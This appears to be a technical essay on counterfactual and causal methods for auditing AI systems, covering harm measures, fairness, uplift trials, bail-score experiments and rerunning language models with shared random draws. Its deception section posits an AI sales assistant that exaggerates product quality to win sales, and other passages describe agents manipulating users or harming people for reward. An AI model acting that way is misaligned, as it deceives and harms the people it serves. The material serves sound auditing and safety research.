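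An experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky illustrates the difference. Most people preferred a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but most also preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with each chance of winning divided by four, so these preferences violate independence if only the payoffs matter. Regret could explain them. If you take the 80% chance and lose, you have given up a certain $3,000. If you take the 20% chance and lose, you would probably have won nothing from the other gamble either. The choices can be consistent if the description of a prospect includes what the other gamble would have paid.

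This shows that harm-averse preferences can be coherent, but not that anyone should have them. Koch and colleagues make the remaining disagreement precise with a fifth axiom, which requires indifference to what would have happened under actions not taken. Adding it to the other four gives ordinary expected utility. Dawid and Senn's approach satisfies this axiom and a harm-averse doctor rejects it, though both positions are consistent with the first four.

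The reply also doesn't solve the measurement problem. Suppose a treatment has the same survival rate in two towns but kills nobody in one and a fifth of patients in the other. A harm-averse doctor must prefer treating patients in the first town, but couldn't tell from any outcome data which town that is. An additive utility avoids this problem, but with two options and two outcomes it can't give killing the extra weight that harm-averse doctors want.

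Koch and colleagues conclude that statisticians should not prescribe utility functions or decide which outcomes people may care about. In their view, a statistician's job is to find the best decision for a given utility and report how uncertain it is. This division of labour is reasonable, but someone still has to decide whether a hospital should accept more deaths overall in order to cause fewer deaths itself.

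### Counterfactuals without determinism

Beckers proposes a compromise between Dawid and Pearl. He agrees with Dawid that models should not contain invented variables and that we have no reason to assume everything is deterministic, but with Pearl that counterfactuals can still have definite probabilities.

Beckers first argues that chance can appear in a model even if the world is deterministic. Suppose the most detailed description of a system is a variable with many values, and its value determines the outcome exactly. A coarser model records only whether the variable has one particular value. When it doesn't, the outcome is uncertain. Pearl would restore certainty by adding another variable that can vary independently of the first. But this would divide the one fully described state into several, which the assumption rules out. The argument therefore depends on there being a most detailed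 level of description, which Beckers considers plausible but does not prove.

His proposal applies to causally complete models, which include everything that influences the outcome except pure chance. In such a model, he treats a person's potential outcomes, Y(0) and Y(1), as independent once all the causes are known. If they were still correlated, no real cause would explain the correlation. Only one of the two outcomes ever happens, and the other is a device for calculation. The outcome that happened therefore provides no extra information about what chance would have done under the other action.

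Beckers's independence assumption gives every counterfactual a single probability. For a patient who died on a drug, the chance that they would have lived without it is the survival rate of untreated patients with exactly the same causes. Dawid suggested a similar assumption in 2000, which is one reason Beckers considers his proposal a natural compromise.

It is hard to know when a model is complete. For the treatment that raises survival from 50% to 80%, assuming independence across all patients gave a harm of 0.1, while assuming it within severity groups gave 0.04. Including further causes could change the figure again. Many causes in medicine are unknown, so assuming that a model is complete is a strong claim, and outcome data alone can't confirm it.

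The compromise also doesn't settle how much harm should matter. In Russian roulette, it implies that switching guns has a 5/42 chance of killing someone who would otherwise have lived. Under an objective that counts such deaths twice as heavily as lives saved, the deadlier gun would still be the better choice. Beckers's account gives the probability of harm a meaning in a world with real chance, but a decision-maker can accept it and still care only about survival.

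Beckers expects his approach to be most useful for systems that people have built, such as computer programs, AI systems and manufacturing processes, because their designers can sometimes list all the relevant causes. The modeller still has to decide what counts as chance. A language model uses a deterministic procedure to generate its random numbers, but Beckers regards this as an implementation detail that a causal model would usually leave out.

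## Common AI safety objectives and the data each needs

Many quantities that AI developers and auditors measure don't depend on the dispute over counterfactuals. An analyst can find a deployed system's incident rate from its logs alone, but also needs randomisation or strong ignorability to measure the effect of a safeguard. Some definitions of fairness, blame and deception, however, concern what would have happened in the same case under different conditions. To estimate these, an analyst needs a causal model, an extra assumption or a change to the definition.

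### Rates, calibration and gaps between groups

The rate of incidents or rule violations is P(Y = 1), where Y is 1 for a case with an incident or violation. It can be estimated directly from the log if somebody checks every case or a random sample. Detection is usually the weakest step, because an unnoticed violation looks like a success in the log.

A risk score is calibrated if P(Y = 1 | score = s) = s. For example, 30% of the cases with a score of 30% should have the bad outcome. An auditor can check calibration by counting outcomes at each score.

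Let G be a person's group and D the decision about them. The gap in decision rates between groups is P(D = 1 | G = 1) − P(D = 1 | G = 0), and a system with no gap satisfies demographic parity. Measuring this gap requires only accurate records of decisions and groups. Other criteria, such as equality of opportunity, also require outcomes. Equality of opportunity compares decision rates only among people with Y = 1, such as borrowers who repay, but a lender doesn't find out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

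Missing outcomes can make even a simple count misleading. Suppose a bail score is 30% for each of 1,000 arrestees, and 300 of them would commit a crime if released, so the score is calibrated. Judges release the 600 who seem safest in person, and 120 of those (20%) commit a crime. The score looks 10 points too high, and a developer who lowered it to 20% would understate the risk of the whole group. The log has no outcomes for the other 400, so from the log alone, the rate for the whole group could be anything from 12% to 52%. Adjustment wouldn't help, because nobody recorded the impressions that guided the judges.

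Recorded outcomes can also differ from the ones that matter. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a city that predicts crime from arrest records, which miss offenders who weren't caught. If 20% of residents in each of two neighbourhoods commit crimes, but police catch half of the offenders in one and a quarter in the other, the arrest rates are 10% and 5%. A score could be perfectly calibrated for arrests and still rate the first neighbourhood as twice as dangerous, even though the crime rates are equal.

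### Effects that require a comparison

The effect of a safeguard on incidents is E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], the incident rate with the safeguard in every case minus the rate with it in none. The difference in incident rates in the raw logs can be far from this figure when staff use a tool mainly in severe cases, as with the prescription checker.

Safety costs in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect reward, are a similar case. In constrained reinforcement learning, the developer sets a limit on some cost, such as collisions:

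maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d

Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight, and d is the limit. *Do No Harm* (Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker, 2024) limits the worst violation in each run instead of the total, because its constraints should hold at every moment. In both versions, a developer who can run the policy can estimate the expected cost by averaging over runs. Estimating it from another policy's logs requires strong ignorability at every step, and overlap is the part of that assumption most likely to fail.

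A model's average influence on users' beliefs is E[B(1)] − E[B(0)], where B(1) is a user's belief after talking to the model about a topic and B(0) is their belief without the conversation. Logs give poor estimates of this difference because people choose what to ask about, often based on what they already believe. A trial that randomly assigns the conversations avoids this problem, but researchers still have to assume that survey answers reflect lasting beliefs.

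Developers face a related problem when they train models on users' preferences. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) points out that a user's goals can influence both the prompt they write and the response they prefer. In a well-known data set of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements, the type of prompt and the user's goal are perfectly correlated. Overlap fails completely because developers have no examples of how users focused on helpfulness would judge the prompts written by users focused on harmlessness.

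### Uplift

Uplift is how much access to a model raises people's chance of succeeding at a dangerous task. It can be the difference between the probability of success with access, P(Y(1) = 1), and without it, P(Y(0) = 1), or their ratio. Usage logs rarely show whether users succeeded, and people who ask a model for help may differ in skill and motivation from people who don't.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured uplift with a randomised trial. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave 77 access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that model the process of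 making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used a model.

The main outcome was success in all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people with access to models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) succeeded, a risk ratio of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). An interval this wide doesn't rule out a large effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without, and so few people succeeded that the trial had little power.

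Other results suggested a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of participants succeeded with AI models and 55.3% without (P = 0.059), and those with models succeeded about six days earlier. In a post hoc analysis that pooled all five tasks, the estimated uplift for a typical task was a factor of 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

Because participants were randomised, these comparisons estimate the average effect of access. They don't show whether a particular participant succeeded because of a model, since nobody did the eight weeks both with and without one. If we treat the observed cell-culture rates as exact, between 13.5% and 44.7% of novices would succeed with a model and fail without it. For a participant who succeeded with a model, the chance that they would otherwise have failed is therefore between 20% and 65%. For the four who completed the core tasks, that chance could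 be anything from 0% to 100%.

If access to a model never makes anyone fail (monotonicity), the cell-culture figure would be exactly 20%. That assumption is doubtful because the models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and reagents in another task. As with harm, more trials of the same kind wouldn't resolve this uncertainty.

A company deciding whether to release a model usually needs only the average effect, which determines how many more people would succeed. Its main difficulty is applying the result to a real threat. Hong and colleagues note that they simplified some of the tasks and that newer models or more practised users might do better. They warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

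### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues call a prediction counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. If D is the prediction and X is everything else on record about the person, this requires:

P(D(g′) = d | X = x, G = g) = P(D(g) = d | X = x, G = g), for every prediction d and group g′

D(g′) is the prediction for the same person as a member of group g′, including any resulting changes in X.

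"Counterfactual Fairness" (Kusner et al., 2017) gives the example of a car insurer that can't observe how aggressively people drive. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one group also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars therefore overcharges this group, even though it doesn't use group membership to set prices.

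Suppose a driver's preference for red equals their aggressiveness, plus 2 if they belong to the group. A member with an aggressiveness of 3 has a preference of 5, but would have had a preference of 3 outside the group. A premium based on preference alone therefore fails the test. To pass, the insurer can first subtract 2 from the preference of each group member, so here it has to use group membership to be fair.

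This calculation assumes that the driver would be equally aggressive in either group and that membership adds 2 for everybody. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) proves that observational data don't identify the quantities behind counterfactual fairness, even with no hidden confounders and a complete causal diagram of which variables affect which. A predictor that is fair under a learned causal model may therefore be unfair under the true one, as *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction* (2019) warns. De Lara suggests a method that makes the arbitrary part explicit by separating the analyst's choice of counterfactual assumption from the parts of the model that experiments can test.

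An auditor can sometimes avoid the problem. Kusner and colleagues prove that a prediction is counterfactually fair if it uses only information that group membership doesn't affect. Checking this requires the causal diagram but no counterfactual probabilities. An auditor can also settle for the average effect of group membership on the prediction. If nothing confounds group membership and the prediction, this effect equals the difference in decision rates between groups. But the average can be zero even if changing group would help some people and hurt others.

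Whether a system passes a test of counterfactual fairness can depend on the causal diagram used. In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) studied COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. High scores were 25 percentage points more common among African-American defendants than among others. The researchers inferred a diagram from the data and background knowledge. It contained no causal path from race to the score, not even one through a defendant's criminal record, so COMPAS passed the test for race. The researchers argue that the gap is unfair anyway.

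Their main contribution is a way to calculate bounds on the answer when the diagram doesn't determine it. They estimate that, for defendants over 30, being under 30 with the same record would have raised the chance of a high score by 3 to 45 percentage points. The direction of the effect is clear, but the range is too wide to show its size.

### Rewards that ignore one causal path

Developers may want a system to pursue a goal without manipulating something along the way, such as a user's political views. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call such a thing delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. Their objective scores an action as if it had no effect on the delicate variable Z:

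E[R(a, Z(ā))]

R is the total reward from action a, and Z(ā) is the value that Z would have had under the default action.

For example, suppose an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and earns 10. If the objective treats the person as still standing there after a push, the agent gains nothing by pushing them, so it takes the long route. It will still use the short route if the person ends up in the river by accident.

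An experiment can identify this objective for a single step, but generally not for several. Suppose a recommendation affects whether a user returns tomorrow, and returning affects both their clicks and their political views. No experiment can show both whether the user returns after the recommendation, which we need to count clicks, and whether the same user would have returned under the default, which we need to work out Z(ā).

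Farquhar and colleagues therefore suggest replacing Z(ā) with a value simulated under a trusted policy, a value predicted by a rule for how Z normally changes, or Z's current value. Using the current value turns the objective into an interventional quantity, the expected reward with Z held fixed at that value. All three substitutes remove the incentive to manipulate Z, even if they estimate Z(ā) badly, because they don't depend on the agent's action.

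Removing the incentive is safe only if Z is unlikely to change for the worse by accident. In a simulated recommendation system, all three methods slowed the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy. But users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations caused some drift.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) avoids the counterfactual by having the agent maximise only its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval of the current step. The paper proves that such an agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, although the agent may still try to influence the approval. The objective is factual because the developer can record both terms for every action.

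### Counterfactuals that experiments can reach

*What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2012) shows exactly which counterfactual probabilities follow from the results of ordinary experiments. *Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) extends what counts as an experiment and shows that researchers can sample some counterfactual quantities directly, including some path-specific ones.

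In one example, an AI system issues speeding tickets from video footage, and auditors want to know whether a car's colour directly affects its decisions. Colour may also affect speed, for example if other drivers react differently to red cars, so they need to know how the system would judge a car that looks red but moves as it did when it was blue. They can find out by changing the car's colour in the footage after the drive.

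This method works because the speed and the decision come from separate processes, and each can receive a different colour. But a case can go through each process only once. A patient's body can't respond to both treatment and no treatment, so the method can't measure counterfactual harm. It doesn't help with the recommendation example either, because the same user would have to face tomorrow's choice twice. *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2026) studies what else analysts can calculate from data collected this way, and gives bounds for quantities that still can't be identified.

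### Side effects compared with doing nothing

A side-effect penalty discourages an agent from causing damage that would not have occurred if it had done nothing. Path-specific objectives are narrower, because they only remove the agent's reason to change something. Let C(π) be the damage when the agent follows its policy π, and C(0) the damage when it does nothing. There are two ways to compare them:

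- **Averages:** E[C(π)] − E[C(0)]
- **Single runs:** E[max{0, C(π) − C(0)}]

Suppose something breaks in a warehouse on 10% of nights, whether or not a robot is working there, so the difference in averages is 0. If the robot breaks things only on nights when something would have broken anyway, the single-run penalty is also 0. But if it prevents all the breakages that would have happened without it and causes new ones on other nights, the penalty is 0.1. Randomizing which nights the robot works makes it possible to estimate the averages, but not to distinguish between these two cases.

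The single-run penalty is counterfactual harm with inaction as the default. It can be estimated when the result of doing nothing is certain. For example, if nothing ever breaks without the robot, the penalty is the breakage rate with the robot.

Vaskov and colleagues test both kinds of comparison in constrained reinforcement learning, using a safe default policy such as braking instead of inaction. Ordinary constraints penalise an agent even for violations it can't avoid, and the usual training method then keeps increasing the penalty, which destabilises learning. Comparing the agent with the default solves this. However, comparing averages can miss runs in which the agent did worse than the default would have, so their strictest constraint compares outcomes under the same random conditions. They report that this constraint produced safer policies than existing methods in simulations of a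 rover driving on roads with uncertain friction and a tractor-trailer parking.

The researchers could make this comparison because they had access to the simulator's noise, so the accuracy of the answer depends on how well the simulator models what would stay the same.

### Blame

Whether a system is to blame for an incident often depends on whether the incident would have happened without it. The standard measure is the probability of necessity:

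PN = P(Y(0) = 0 | A = 1, Y = 1)

This is the chance that a case with an incident would have had none if the system had not acted. The 20% to 65% range for a successful novice in the cell-culture task is for the same quantity, with success in place of an incident.

Under monotonicity, PN equals (p₁ − p₀) / p₁, where p₁ and p₀ are the incident rates in a trial with and without the action. The same expression is the lower bound behind the doubling-of-risk rule. Vaskov and colleagues note that some researchers instead assign blame by the action's average effect, which is how much worse it made the expected outcome. A trial can estimate this effect for each type of situation. But the estimate is the same whether or not an incident followed, so it measures how risky the action was, not whether it caused a particular incident.

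### Intention and deception

Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed a definition of intention based on structural causal models in 2018. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, object that under it, an agent can intend outcomes that it doesn't believe it can influence. In their own basic definition, an agent intends outcome o when it takes action a if guaranteeing o under some other action a′ would make a′ just as good:

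E[U | a′, with o guaranteed] ≥ E[U | a]

In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the payment is worth 100 to him and the garage 20, so the fire gains him 80 and doing nothing gains him 0. If the payment were guaranteed, doing nothing would be worth 100, so he intends to get the payment. If the destruction of Alice's car were guaranteed, doing nothing would still be worth 0, so he doesn't intend to destroy it.

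The full definition also covers agents that have several reasons for acting or that intend an outcome only in some circumstances. It depends on the agent's beliefs and utility, which logs don't contain. An agent can intend an outcome only if its decision affects the outcome and the outcome affects its utility, so a causal diagram can sometimes rule out intention. Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition, which is equivalent to the full one if the agent adapts optimally to changes in its environment and changes its behaviour only to gain utility. Auditors can then test for intention by guaranteeing the outcome and checking whether the agent acts differently.

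Deception, on the usual understanding, involves an intention to cause a false belief. Suppose auditors test an AI sales assistant and, in a randomly chosen half of the conversations, arrange for the customer to have already paid. The assistant exaggerates the product's quality in 5% of those conversations and in 40% of the others, where the sale is still open. It follows that in between 35% and 40% of all the conversations, the assistant would exaggerate if the sale were open but not if the customer had already paid. When the assistant exaggerates during an open sale, there is therefore at least an 87.5% chance that it would not have done so if the customer had already paid. This is good evidence that the exaggerations serve to win sales, provided that the assistant treats the arranged payment as real.

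Auditors can also choose a definition that requires less data. They can estimate the rate of false statements with only a log and a fact-checker, but they need a trial to estimate the average effect of those statements on users' beliefs. Either estimate may be enough to decide whether a system is safe to deploy, even though neither establishes intent.

### Summary of data requirements

| Depends on | Objective | Formula | Data that suffice | Assumption most likely to fail |
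|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Incident or violation rate | P(Y = 1) | Logs of the deployed system | Staff detect every incident |
| What happened | Calibration | P(Y = 1 given score s) = s | Logs with outcomes | Every case has a recorded outcome |
| What happened | Gap in decision rates | P(D = 1 given G = 1) − P(D = 1 given G = 0) | Logs of decisions and groups | Group records are accurate |
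| One action at a time | Expected cost in reinforcement learning | E[Σ γᵗcₜ] | Runs of the policy, or other logs with strong ignorability | Overlap over many steps |
| One action at a time | Effect of a safeguard | E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)] | A trial, or logs with strong ignorability | No hidden confounders |
| One action at a time | Influence on beliefs | E[B(1)] − E[B(0)] | A trial, or logs with strong ignorability | Survey answers reflect lasting beliefs |
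| One action at a time | Uplift | P(Y(1) = 1) / P(Y(0) = 1) | A trial, or logs with strong ignorability | The result applies to real threats |
| One action at a time | Side effects, comparing averages | E[C(π)] − E[C(0)] | A trial, or logs with strong ignorability | Conditions stay the same after the trial |
| Several actions in the same case | Regret | E[max Y(k) − Y(a)] | A trial, for differences between policies only | No hidden confounders, if using logs |
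| Several actions in the same case | Counterfactual harm | E[max{0, U(ā) − U(a)}] | A trial plus an assumption about how outcomes are paired | The pairing assumption |
| Several actions in the same case | Side effects, comparing single runs | E[max{0, C(π) − C(0)}] | A simulator with known noise, or a trial if inaction has a certain result | The simulator's noise matches reality |
| Several actions in the same case | Counterfactual fairness | D(g′) and D(g) have the same distribution given x and g | A causal diagram, if group doesn't affect the inputs; otherwise a full causal model | The diagram or model is right |
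| Several actions in the same case | Path-specific objective | E[R(a, Z(ā))] | A trial for one step; a causal model or simulator for more | Z doesn't get worse by accident |
| Several actions in the same case | Blame | P(Y(0) = 0 given A = 1, Y = 1) | A trial plus monotonicity | Monotonicity |
| Several actions in the same case | Intention, including intent to deceive | E[U given a′, with o guaranteed] ≥ E[U given a] | Tests that guarantee the outcome | The agent adapts optimally |

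## Auditing with logs, experiments and reruns

The conclusions an auditor can draw about a system depend on their access to it. With only the logs, they can only observe the cases as they happened. If they can run an experiment, they control which cases get which version of the system. If they can rerun the software, they can put the same case through it twice.

### What logs support

Suppose a log contains 1,000 untreated patients, of whom 500 recovered, and 1,000 treated patients, of whom 800 recovered. Harm is the share of patients who would recover without the treatment but not with it. With 95% margins for sampling error, an auditor can report:

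| Statement | Result | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate of treated patients | 80% (±2.5 points) | Accurate records |
| Effect of the treatment on recovery | +30 points (±4) | Accurate records, strong ignorability |
| Harm | 0 to 20% (±2.5 points at the upper end) | Accurate records, strong ignorability |
| Harm, however staff chose whom to treat | 0 to 35% (±2 points at the upper end) | Accurate records |

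The last row allows for any amount of confounding. The 200 treated patients who did not recover might all have recovered without treatment, and the 500 untreated patients who recovered might all have failed to recover with it. Together they are 700 of the 2,000 patients, so the upper limit is 35%. Assuming strong ignorability lowers it to 20%.

The margin of error for the upper end of the range in the third row is 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 1,000), or about 0.025. With a million patients in each group, it would be less than 0.001. Harm could still be anything from 0 to 0.2, because a larger log makes the estimates of the two ends more precise but doesn't bring them closer together. Kallus separates these two kinds of uncertainty, and an audit report should too. If an auditor wrote "10%, plus or minus 10 points", readers might think 10% was the most likely value and more data would narrow the range.

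With 1,000 patients per group, the sampling error is only an eighth of the width of the range, so an auditor would usually learn more by recording another covariate than by adding more patients. In the earlier example with the same recovery rates, recording severity cut the upper bound from 0.2 to 0.075.

Kallus also shows how to use the bounds to limit the average effect on the people who fare worst. In this example, the average effect on the worst-affected quarter of patients is between −0.8 and 0. At −0.8, the treatment harms 20% of all patients, who make up four fifths of that quarter. A hospital board may find this range easier to interpret than a bound on a joint probability, but it contains the same information.

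If a system gives each group of patients the option with the better average result for that group, Kallus's lower bound on the harm from its choices, compared with the opposite choices, is always zero. An auditor with the same covariates as the system therefore can't prove that it harms anyone in this sense, though the upper bound on harm may be high.

### A randomised trial of a risk score

An experiment removes the doubt about how staff chose, but only for what the experimenter randomises. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analyses a trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin. The PSA uses age and criminal history to score an arrestee's risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation to the judge, who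 can ignore it.

The judge chose between a signature bond, which releases the arrestee on a promise to return, and cash bail, which requires a deposit. A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived. The judge received the scores and the recommendation for even-numbered cases and decided without them for odd-numbered cases. The judge made the bail decision in both groups, so that decision was not randomised.

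The first analysis covered 1,891 people, with one year of follow-up:

| | Without the PSA (943 cases) | With the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Missed court | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

Imai and colleagues found little overall effect on decisions or behaviour. Whether the judge saw the PSA was randomised, so these comparisons don't depend on why the judge chose bail in a particular case. However, they don't show how many individuals the PSA affected. The new-crime rates alone are consistent with anywhere from 0 to 27% of people committing a new crime only if the judge saw the PSA.

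The researchers also asked whether the PSA made the judge stricter with the right people. They sorted arrestees into those who would behave well whatever the judge decided, those whose misconduct a stricter decision would prevent, and those who would misbehave regardless. This sorting depends on each person's outcomes under several decisions, so it requires assumptions that the trial doesn't guarantee.

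One assumption is monotonicity, which here means that a stricter decision never causes misconduct. Imai and colleagues note that it would fail if the strain of raising bail money drove someone to crime. From monotonicity and the trial's design, we can infer the direction of the PSA's effect on decisions about preventable cases. For instance, if showing the PSA reduces crime, the judge must have become stricter with people whose crimes a stricter decision would prevent.

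To estimate the size of the effect, the researchers also had to assume that the bail decision was unconfounded. This is doubtful, because lawyers sometimes told the judge about an arrestee's job, family or time in the community, and the researchers had no record of it. They therefore repeated the analysis assuming correlations of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3 between the unrecorded influences on the decision and those on the arrestee's risk. The results were largely similar, although estimates for women became very uncertain.

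Under these assumptions, about 67% of arrestees would appear in court whatever the judge decided, and 20% would miss court regardless. Another 6% would appear if given a small cash bond, and the remaining 7% would need a larger one. There were hints that the PSA made the judge more lenient with women at every risk level and stricter with higher-risk men. The PSA had no discernible effect on racial differences.

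*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results after two and a half years of randomisation and a two-year follow-up. New crimes occurred in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it. The PSA also had no significant effect on missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail or racial fairness.

Showing judges the PSA did change some decisions. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the judge saw the PSA, compared with 58% when the judge didn't. Danser and colleagues suggest that these changes made no difference to crime because the PSA predicted risk poorly and bail deterred few people. They estimate that only about 5% of arrestees would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail.

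If that 5% figure applied to the people with a score of 5, moving 13% of them from signature bonds to cash bail would prevent misconduct by only about 0.65% of the group. Only a huge trial could detect a change that small. But the 5% concerns two outcomes for the same person, so estimating it requires assumptions beyond randomisation, and Danser and colleagues call the explanation their best guess.

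### Outcomes missing for people on cash bail

A trial can show that a tool doesn't reduce crime and still not show whether it leads to better decisions. If a good decision means releasing everyone who would behave well, an auditor needs to know how the people who got cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. The records don't contain this, either for people who paid the bail or for people who stayed in jail.

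Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found a way to compare decisions without filling in the missing outcomes. They count a decision as wrong if the judge gives a signature bond to someone who then misbehaves, or imposes cash bail on someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond. The records show how common the first error is. The change in the second follows from the randomisation:

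1. Everyone who would behave well on a signature bond either gets one or gets needless cash bail.
2. Random assignment makes the total share of such people the same with and without the PSA, apart from chance.
3. If the PSA raises the share who get a signature bond and behave well by some amount, it must therefore lower the share who get needless bail by the same amount.

The counts for new crime in the trial's first analysis illustrate this:

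| Share of all cases | Without the PSA | With the PSA | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 22.38% | 21.31% | −1.07 |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 52.39% | 53.06% | +0.67 |
| Needless cash bail | Unknown | Unknown | −0.67 |
| All wrong decisions | Unknown | Unknown | −1.74 |

The margin of error on the last figure is about 7 points, so these data don't show that the PSA helped. Ben-Michael and colleagues reach the same conclusion from an updated version of the data.

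As with regret, the change in the error rate is identifiable but its level is not. Without the PSA, the judge's error rate could have been anywhere from 23% to 48%, depending on how many people on cash bail would have behaved well on a signature bond.

This comparison doesn't assume that the bail decision was unconfounded, which is a big advantage when judges use information that nobody records. It does assume that the PSA affected arrestees only through the choice between a signature bond and cash bail. This assumption would fail if, for example, the judge also used the PSA to decide whom to monitor, since monitoring could change how people behave on a signature bond.

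Auditors can also use the same trial to learn something about a system that makes the decisions alone, even though none did. The auditor runs the algorithm on every case and compares its recommendation with the judge's decision. When the two agree, they are equally right or wrong. When the algorithm recommends cash bail and the judge gave a signature bond, the auditor can tell from the records which was right.

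The difficult cases are those in which the algorithm recommended a signature bond and the judge imposed cash bail. They made up 9.4% of cases without the PSA and 7.4% with it. In each one, exactly one of the two was wrong, so the unknown outcome can shift the difference between their error counts by two. Using only the cases without the PSA, the possible difference in error rates would span about 19 percentage points. Adding the cases with the PSA, the other half of the trial, narrows this to at most 15, because there the judge released more of the people the algorithm recommended releasing.

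These bounds were narrow enough to show that the PSA alone would have imposed needless cash bail more often than the judge did. For violent crime, the judge's decisions were better if needless bail is considered at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who then commits a violent crime. For missed court dates, the threshold was 1.63. The researchers tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the data showed the PSA alone to be better.

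They also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an older language model from Meta, and asked it to decide. It too was harsher than the judge and imposed more needless bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues point out that researchers can use one trial to evaluate any system whose decisions they can compute from the recorded inputs. The result for Llama 3 is weak evidence about current models, but an auditor could test those on the same cases.

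The definition of a wrong decision considers only how people would behave on a signature bond. Cash bail for someone who would offend either way therefore counts as correct, even though it does not prevent the offense. If only about 5% of arrestees respond to bail, many of the "correct" bail decisions are of this kind. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and explain that a definition that also considered behavior under cash bail would require stronger assumptions.

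### Rerunning software with the same random draws

An auditor may be able to rerun software, though they can't send an arrestee through the same hearing twice. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) gives the example of an agent that walks through whichever of two gates is open and picks up a reward. The paper explains that an analyst with access to the internals of the agent and its environment can reset the episode, open the other gate and watch what happens. Without that access, the analyst has to predict the agent's behaviour from knowledge of similar agents, and can't say anything meaningful if there is no suitable group to compare it with.

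If a program is deterministic, a rerun gives a definite answer. Language models usually generate their words partly at random, so the auditor has to decide how to handle the random draws.

Suppose a developer replaces a chatbot's system prompt (its standing instructions). On one question, the chatbot gives an unsafe answer 50% of the time with the old prompt and 20% of the time with the new one. An auditor wants to know how often the new prompt does harm, meaning the answer is unsafe with the new prompt but would have been safe with the old one.

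An auditor can rerun the chatbot by drawing a number between 0 and 1 and using it for both prompts. The answer is unsafe with the new prompt if the number is below 0.2, and with the old prompt if it is below 0.5. Every draw that gives an unsafe answer with the new prompt also gives one with the old prompt, so the harm is 0. If the auditor makes a fresh draw for each prompt, the harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Both methods give the same error rates and the same net improvement of 30 points.

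A rule for pairing the random draws in two runs is called a coupling. Fixing the draws doesn't settle which coupling is right, because the effect of a draw depends on how the programmer wrote the sampler. Suppose the chatbot has three possible answers:

| | Refusal | Vague answer | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| Old prompt | 5% | 45% | 50% |

A simple sampler divides the line from 0 to 1 into one segment per answer, each as long as the answer's probability, and picks the answer where a random draw lands. If the order is refusal, vague, unsafe, then unsafe answers occupy the stretch above 0.8 with the new prompt and above 0.5 with the old one. The first stretch lies inside the second, so the harm is 0. If the order is refusal, unsafe, vague, they occupy 0.7 to 0.9 with the new prompt and 0.05 to 0.55 with the old one. No draw is unsafe under both prompts,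 so the harm is 0.2. Reordering the list therefore moves the harm from one end of its possible range to the other, though no user would notice the change.

Researchers who generate counterfactual text from language models often use a different sampler, called Gumbel-max. It adds separate random noise to the log-probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and picks the token with the highest total. To find out what the model would have written after a different prompt, they reuse the same noise with the probabilities the model computes from the new prompt. If the original noise values are lost, they can draw new ones consistent with the original text.

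With Gumbel-max, the order of the list no longer matters. The output also can't switch to an alternative unless the new prompt makes that alternative more likely relative to the original choice. For the three answers above, Gumbel-max gives a harm of about 0.015. The restriction on switching is attractive, but Gumbel-max is still a choice of coupling, and data on how often each answer occurs can't show that it is the right one.

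In longer texts, once two runs differ by a single word, the next draw applies to a different sentence in each. The auditor can still reuse every draw, but it is less clear in what sense the two runs share the same randomness.

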